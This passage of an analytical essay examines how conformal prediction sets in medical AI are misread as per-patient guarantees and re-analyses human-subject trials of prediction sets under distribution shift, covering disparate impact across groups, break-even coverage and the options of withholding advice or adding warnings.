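A false coverage figure does more damage if a clinician thinks it applies to the patient in front of her, or that it holds in any hospital. Jessica Hullman's blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* describes both mistakes in medical papers. Her main example of the first is a *Nature Medicine* commentary, *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* (Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2023), which calls for "personalized measures of uncertainty" and names conformal prediction as a way to get them. A prediction set does depend on the individual patient's data, but the coverage percentage is an average over patients.

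The same mistake is easy to find in other papers. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a paper on skin lesions, correctly calls the guarantee marginal, but in the next sentence says the method gives an uncertainty bound "for each individual". *Uncertainties in outcome modelling in radiation oncology* introduces conformal prediction as a method that works at the individual patient level.

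Hullman also objects to papers that describe the nonconformity score as a measure of how unusual a new patient is, as if it could detect a shift. A model can give even a wrong label a good score on a very unusual film. She adds that no method is robust to shift without some assumption about the shift. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* comes close to claiming otherwise when it says that conformal prediction "can overcome domain shifts", although it then mentions new calibration data, which is what restores the guarantee.

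She also criticises sceptics who dismiss all conformal methods because the simplest version has only marginal coverage. She points out that other versions provide coverage for each group or under specified kinds of shift.

One reader replied that his prediction intervals for individuals' health-insurance claims had kept very good coverage over long periods, even though his drift measures suggested that everything was drifting all the time. He had expected Covid to disrupt the intervals, but it did not. This is an anecdote about one kind of data, but it fits Lee's finding that a detectable shift is a poor indicator of lost coverage. The same reader doubted that population coverage should matter much to an individual deciding whether to have a biopsy. Another reader asked whether he could say that a set expresses uncertainty about one patient without quantifying it. Hullman thought a similar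 statement was acceptable, provided nobody took it to give the true probability for that patient.

The four people who wrote the *Nature Medicine* commentary later contributed to a longer paper, *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025). It says that the sets are specific to each individual but that the guarantee is "only marginal", and it treats a guarantee for individuals as an unsolved problem. It also stresses that the guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, which is true but can mislead. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory* (2025) argues that the guarantee's practical value depends heavily on that size, and that large calibration sets often cannot be obtained in medicine.

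None of these texts measures whether a misreading changed a doctor's decision, but the likely consequences can be inferred. A doctor who thinks the 95% coverage applies to each patient will assume a 5% risk of error when triaging a patient whose real risk may be 12.5%. A hospital that thinks population shift doesn't affect the method has no reason to pay for an audit.

### Who bears the loss?

The harm may also fall unevenly across groups. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which a common remedy for uneven coverage, a separate threshold for each group, made the benefits of prediction sets less equal. The trial had no change of population, and overall coverage stayed close to the intended 90%.

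They recruited 600 people online, 200 for each of three tasks: naming a person's occupation from a photograph, naming it from a short biography, and recognising the emotion in an actor's voice. The groups were made up of the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings, not the participants. In each task, 50 participants had no help, and the other 150 were split equally among three kinds of prediction set. The first kind was conformal with a single threshold, and the second was conformal with a threshold for each group. The third, called average-k, was not conformal and used a cut-off chosen to give a certain average set size.

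The table gives odds ratios compared with no help. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a ratio of 1.4 would raise a person's accuracy from 60% to about 68%.

| Task | Group | Single threshold | Threshold per group | Average-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Younger | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| Photographs | Middle | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| Photographs | Older | 1.08 | 0.91 | 1.17 |
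| Photographs | Age unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| Biographies | Female | 1.46 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Biographies | Male | 1.63 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| Voices | Female | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| Voices | Male | 1.36 | 1.12 | 1.30 |

In all three tasks, the gap between the most and least helped groups was wider with separate thresholds than with a single one. For photographs of older people and people of unknown age, participants with separate thresholds did slightly worse than participants without help, though both differences could be due to chance.

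Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size. Reaching 90% coverage for a group that is hard for the model to classify requires larger sets, which help people less. On the photographs, separate thresholds cut the largest difference in coverage between groups from 11.4 points to 2.6, but raised the largest difference in average set size from 0.75 labels to 3.16. Across the experiments, unequal benefits were associated with unequal set sizes but showed no clear relation to differences in coverage. They therefore recommend equalising set sizes, or how often each group gets a single label.

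The biographies are a counterexample to the recommendation. The average-k sets differed in size by only 0.01 labels between men and women, yet they produced the largest gap of the three methods on that task. The weak relation with coverage also comes from groups whose coverage differed by at most about 11 points, so it can't show that a group whose coverage had fallen to 50% would be no worse off.

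A hospital that recalibrates for each group after a shift could still have the problem the trial found. Prediction sets would grow most for the patients whose coverage had fallen furthest, and their doctors might gain little from the longer lists. Leaving the old threshold in place would keep those sets short, but more of them would omit the true diagnosis.

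## Is a shifted set still more useful than the top prediction?

A prediction set that includes the model's top prediction contains the true answer whenever the top prediction is right, and sometimes when it is wrong. Its coverage is therefore at least as high as the top prediction's accuracy, for any model and any shift. Suppose a hospital's sets cover 70% of patients instead of the promised 90%. Showing doctors only the top prediction would remove the false 90% figure, but doctors would see the true diagnosis less often.

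The argument requires every set to include the top label, and some sets don't. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* lists the empty set among the four possible outputs for a yes-or-no diagnosis, and the score 1 − p can produce one, as in the earlier example with eight equally likely diseases. Some versions of APS and RAPS randomly drop the last label, which can leave a one-label set empty. With a separate threshold for each label, a set can include a label with a probability of 0.3 and leave out one with 0.5. A designer can prevent this by adding the top label whenever it is missing, which makes the set one label longer and cannot lower coverage.

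Higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean more right answers, because the user still has to choose from the set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users. An expert verifier recognises the true label whenever the set contains it, so her accuracy equals coverage. A random guesser picks a label from the set at random. Suppose the top prediction is right 55% of the time, and sets of five labels cover 80% of cases. Using the sets instead of the top prediction raises the expert verifier's accuracy by 25 points, to 80%, but lowers the random guesser's by 39 points, to 16%.

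Real users fall somewhere between the two, and real prediction sets may contain unlikely labels, as they often did in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*.

### An experiment with corrupted photographs

The ImageNet experiment by Zhang and colleagues appears to be the only one that compares prediction sets with top predictions on shifted images. They recruited 600 people online and asked each to label 16 photographs, four ordinary and 12 corrupted. Participants chose from 1,000 labels, which they could search by keyword or browse in a tree of categories.

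They divided the participants equally among four displays:

- no help;
- the model's top prediction, with its softmax probability;
- the ten most likely labels, with their probabilities;
- a RAPS set with 95% nominal coverage, in order of probability but without the numbers.

All participants could give an answer that was not on the display. Each correct answer earned 25 cents, and participants could presumably tell which answers were right from a running total of their earnings.

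Zhang and colleagues tried 15 types of corruption at the highest severity and used the five that reduced the top prediction's accuracy most: snow, frost and three kinds of blur. People without help also did worse on these images, labelling 38% of them correctly, compared with 53% of the ordinary photographs.

Zhang and colleagues called an image easy if the model gave its true label a probability of at least about 49%, and hard otherwise. The top prediction is therefore nearly always right on easy images and usually wrong on hard ones. Images that are hard for the model need not be hard for people. They then divided the easy and hard images by the length of their prediction sets and chose ten corrupted photographs for each combination of difficulty and length.

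| Corrupted images | Average set size | Top prediction right | True label among the ten | True label in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, smaller sets | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Easy, larger sets | 28.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard, smaller sets | 30.1 | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Hard, larger sets | 90.8 | 10% | 20% | 90% |

The next table shows how often participants gave the right label. The 38% for easy images without help is calculated from the overall average.

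| Corrupted images | No help | Top prediction | Ten labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 38% | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, smaller sets | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, larger sets | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |
| All | 38% | 59% | 59% | 63% |

On easy images, all three displays always contained the true label, so coverage can't explain why people did ten points worse with sets than with the top prediction. They did worse because they had to find the right label among others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the probabilities made the ten-label list easier to use than the sets, but length may explain much of the difference, because the sets averaged about 17 labels over all the easy images. Zhang and colleagues describe the sets as shorter than the list, but the average of five labels they cite covers only the easy images with smaller sets.

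On hard images, people did better with sets than with either of the other two displays. They did worse with the top prediction than with no help, apparently because a wrong label led some of them away from an answer they would otherwise have found. This resembles the counterfactual harm that Straitouri and colleagues try to limit, although these participants could reject the advice.

For hard images with smaller sets, people's answers were also closer to the correct category with a set than with the top prediction, averaging 4.2 steps away in the category tree rather than 6.2. Correct answers count as zero steps, so part of this gap comes from the difference in accuracy.

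### Where the four-point advantage comes from

Hullman and colleagues cite a four-point advantage for prediction sets on the shifted images and describe such effects as small. The figure is consistent with the much larger differences in the table. Half the corrupted images were easy, and sets cost people 10.1 points on those. On hard images with smaller sets, a quarter of the total, they gained 28.2 points, and on the remaining quarter they gained 10.2. The average is

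½ × (−10.1) + ¼ × 28.2 + ¼ × 10.2 = 4.6 points,

which matches the published 63% and 59% apart from rounding.

With the gains and losses measured here, sets therefore have an overall advantage only if more than about a third of the images are hard. Zhang and colleagues' published counts imply that about a quarter of the ordinary photographs and about 70% of the corrupted ones were hard. So the case for sets is stronger when a shift makes the top prediction fail more often, provided that the sets still contain the true label.

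An earlier abstract on Zhang and colleagues' lab website says that prediction sets "excel" at helping people label shifted images. The published paper claims only "some advantage" in the setting they studied, a description that fits the results better.

Asking participants how much they valued their display would not have revealed which display was better. When asked what they would pay to use their display for another 16 images, people with prediction sets offered an average of $1.78, people with the top prediction $1.70, and people with ten labels $1.84.

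### The sets in the trial had kept their promise

The sets contained the true label for 38 of the 40 corrupted images, which is exactly the nominal 95%. On the hard images, the top prediction was right for one in 20, while the sets still contained the true label for 90%. The trial therefore didn't test how people use sets whose coverage has fallen far below the nominal level.

In a blog post about the trial, Jessica Hullman, one of the four researchers, says that ideally they would have tested some cases where the stated guarantee was false. She says that with the corruptions they used, they would have had to cherry-pick images to make the sets' coverage fail as badly as the top prediction's accuracy. Coverage fails under other shifts without cherry-picking, as it did with the drawings and cartoons in Kasa and Taylor's test.

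Even for the trial's own corruptions, the 40 chosen images were unusually favourable to the sets. Zhang and colleagues also measured coverage on all 25,000 images that they corrupted in each of the five ways:

| Corruption | Top prediction right | True label among the ten | True label in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 52% | 81% | 91% |
| Snow | 51% | 79% | 86% |
| Frost | 43% | 70% | 76% |
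| Zoom blur | 38% | 66% | 73% |
| Glass blur | 29% | 55% | 72% |

On average, the sets covered 80% of these images and the ten-label lists covered 70%. The difference in the trial was 25 points rather than ten, so some of the sets' advantage in the trial probably came from the choice of images.

The choice of hard images also favoured sets over the top prediction. If about 30% of the corrupted images were easy, and both displays were right on nearly all of them, the sets would have covered about 71% of the hard images and the top prediction would have been right on about 18%. In the trial, the sets covered 90% of the hard images and the top prediction was right on 5%.

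Ten images for each combination is also a small sample. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model allows for differences between participants but not between individual images, so its margins of error are too narrow for generalizing to other photographs.

Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether a larger set would still help if its coverage fell. They propose experiments that vary how much coverage is lost, and one in which the images become harder for the model but not for people. No such experiment seems to have appeared since.

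### How far could coverage fall?

The trial's averages allow a rough estimate of how much coverage the sets could lose before people did just as well with the top prediction. The break-even figures below are calculated from those averages, and Zhang and colleagues do not report them.

Assume that people find the true label only if it is in the set, and that they then choose it as often as they did in the trial. For hard images with smaller sets, people were right 45.1% of the time at 90% coverage, so they chose the true label in 45.1/0.9, or 50%, of the cases where it was available. They would do no better than people with the top prediction, who were right 16.9% of the time, once coverage fell to 16.9/0.50, or 34%. The same calculation gives the other break-even points:

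| Sets fall level with | Hard images, smaller sets | Hard images, larger sets |
|---|---|---|
| Top prediction | 34% | 72% |
| Ten labels | 72% | 53% |
| No help | 47% | 92% |

On hard images with larger sets, people did slightly better without help even at the trial's 90% coverage, so coverage would have to be above 90% for the sets to match no help. All the figures are imprecise. Within the published margins of error, the break-even coverage against the top prediction could be anywhere from 24% to 45% for the smaller sets and from 58% to 90% for the larger ones.

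People can also find the true label when the set omits it. About half of the participants with sets gave at least one answer from outside the set on the corrupted images. Let s be the share of such cases in which they find the true label, A their accuracy with the set at 90% coverage, and T the accuracy of people with the top prediction. The break-even coverage is then

0.9 × (T − s) / (A − s).

When the sets start out ahead (A is greater than T), the break-even coverage falls as s rises. For hard images with smaller sets, an s of 10% lowers it from 34% to 18%. The top prediction was wrong on all ten images in that group, so people who saw it got 16.9% of answers right on their own. If people with sets did equally well when the set failed, s would also be 16.9% and the break-even coverage would be zero, so the set would be at least as good as the top prediction at any level of coverage.

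For hard images with larger sets, the top prediction was right on one image in ten. Even if everyone accepted it whenever it was right, people must have found the true label on their own for about 34% of the images where it was wrong. Setting s to 34% lowers the break-even coverage from 72% to 35%.

A long wrong list might do more than a single wrong label to discourage people from searching. The ten-label lists provide some evidence of this, and they are the closest the trial came to testing a failed set. On hard images with larger sets, the lists contained the true label for two images in ten. People who saw them were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 40.9% for those who saw the top prediction and 52.2% for those without help. If people with the lists chose the true label 54% of the time when it was listed, they found it for about 24% of the images where the list lacked it. If s is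 24%, the break-even coverage is 56%.

In the three order-record tasks where Lee tested RAPS, coverage fell by 10, 35 and 68 points. Starting from 90%, that would leave about 80%, 55% and 22%. The first is above both break-even points (34% and 72%), the second is between them, and the third is below both. This shows only that losses large enough to cross the break-even points occur in real data, because clerks filling in payment terms may be much better or worse at using a set than people labelling photographs.

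The whole mix of cases matters more to a deployer than the hard ones alone. Half the images in the trial were easy, and the sets were ten points behind the top prediction on those. If people never find the correct label when the set omits it, the sets' overall advantage disappears when coverage on hard images falls to about 73%. If they find it in 17% of such cases with smaller sets and 24% with larger ones, the advantage disappears at about 60%. Estimated coverage on the full collection of hard images is 71%, which is between these figures, and the top prediction did better on that collection than in the trial. So it is unclear which display would have been better for a randomly chosen corrupted photograph.

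All these estimates assume that people's own ability stays the same as coverage falls. If heavier blur caused the drop in coverage, people would do worse with every display. If a new scanner made the program less accurate but did not affect the doctors, the doctors would do better without help than people did in this trial, and a misleading display would lower their accuracy more.

### Withholding the advice

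Zhang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to withhold predictions for hard shifted images that need large sets. On those images, people without help did about as well as people given sets, without having to read 91 labels, and did 11 points better than people given the top prediction.

But a deployer can see only the length of the set, not which images are hard, because the definition of hard uses the true label. Set length doesn't reliably separate the two, since easy images with larger sets averaged 28 labels and hard images with smaller sets averaged 30. A rule that withheld sets of about 30 labels would have removed useful help from both groups, and accuracy in the hard group would have fallen from 45% to 24%. Withholding only much longer sets would have reduced accuracy only slightly in the trial, but it would also have had little benefit.

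Withholding is more attractive if people remain accurate after the shift. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) uses simulations to study systems that decide whether a person or the model should handle each case. In one test, the model learned from handwritten digits and then had to read photographs of house numbers. People were assumed to read both about equally well, and the paper's method for severe shifts clearly outperformed the alternatives. In the photograph trial, by contrast, unaided people were 15 percentage points less accurate on the corrupted images, and withholding everything would have left them at 38% accuracy instead of 59% or 63%.

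### A list of fixed length

A list of ten labels is quicker to read than a set of 91, but it can't grow when the model becomes less certain. The ten-label list contained the true label for 98% of ordinary photographs and for 55% to 81% of images with the five corruptions. In the trial, people with ten labels did no better overall on the corrupted images than people with the top prediction. They did better on hard images with smaller prediction sets, but worse on easy images and on hard images with larger prediction sets.

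Cresswell and colleagues found that, without a shift, conformal sets helped people more than fixed-length lists with the same coverage. If a shift makes the model confidently wrong, this advantage could disappear, because the sets can become shorter than the fixed list and may then contain the correct answer less often.

### Recalibrated confidence

The top prediction in the trial came with the model's uncorrected softmax probability, which is often too high on shifted images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later work compare prediction sets with recalibrated probabilities. A hospital needs labels from its new population to recalibrate either the probabilities or the sets reliably.

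We can estimate the most that better confidence figures could have achieved. Suppose they had led people to ignore the top prediction on hard images, so that people did as well there as they would have without help, and to use it as before on easy ones. Their accuracy on the corrupted images would have been

½ × 89.6% + ¼ × 23.6% + ¼ × 52.2% = 63.8%,

the same as the average for people with sets when calculated from the same table. No confidence figure separates right from wrong predictions perfectly, so the real result would be lower. Still, part of the sets' advantage over the top prediction may come from its misleading probabilities.

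People may not respond to better probabilities as expected. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 300 people judged how likely an image was to show a blast, an immature blood cell. During training, one group saw an overly cautious model's original probabilities, another saw recalibrated ones, and a third saw only yes-or-no predictions. The miscalibrated model improved people's own calibration. But the experiment concerned what people learned from a model, and that model was too cautious. Models are usually overconfident after a shift, so the result doesn't show that a hospital should leave its probabilities uncorrected.

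A single prediction, even with a correct probability, can also leave out a less likely but more serious possibility. One reader of Hullman's post gave the example of a chatbot user whose symptoms probably mean heartburn but could mean a heart attack. The best advice may be to go to hospital, but a display that shows only "heartburn, 80%" doesn't mention the heart attack. A prediction set might include it, though the reader preferred a separate probability for each condition, so that the decision could account for how serious each one is.

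### A set with a warning

A hospital that has lost confidence in its 90% figure could keep showing the sets but remove the percentage, or warn that nobody has checked coverage on its own patients. Hullman argues in her post that an interval with a false guarantee can still be useful if it makes people think more broadly or take uncertainty seriously, though she concedes that it is hard to say exactly how. The hard images in the trial support her argument only in part, because their sets still had 90% coverage.

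No experiment seems to have tested a prediction set with such a warning. A warning could help people look beyond a set that omits the truth, but it could also lead them to reject a correct label in a good set. Suppose it raises the share of missing labels that people find from 10% to 25%, and lowers the share of available true labels that they choose from 50% to 45%. With coverage c, the warning improves accuracy if

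15 × (1 − c) > 5 × c,

which means that coverage must be below 75%. At 90% coverage, the same warning would lower accuracy by three points. A hospital without new labels can truthfully say that its coverage is unknown, but it cannot tell whether saying so will improve its doctors' diagnoses.
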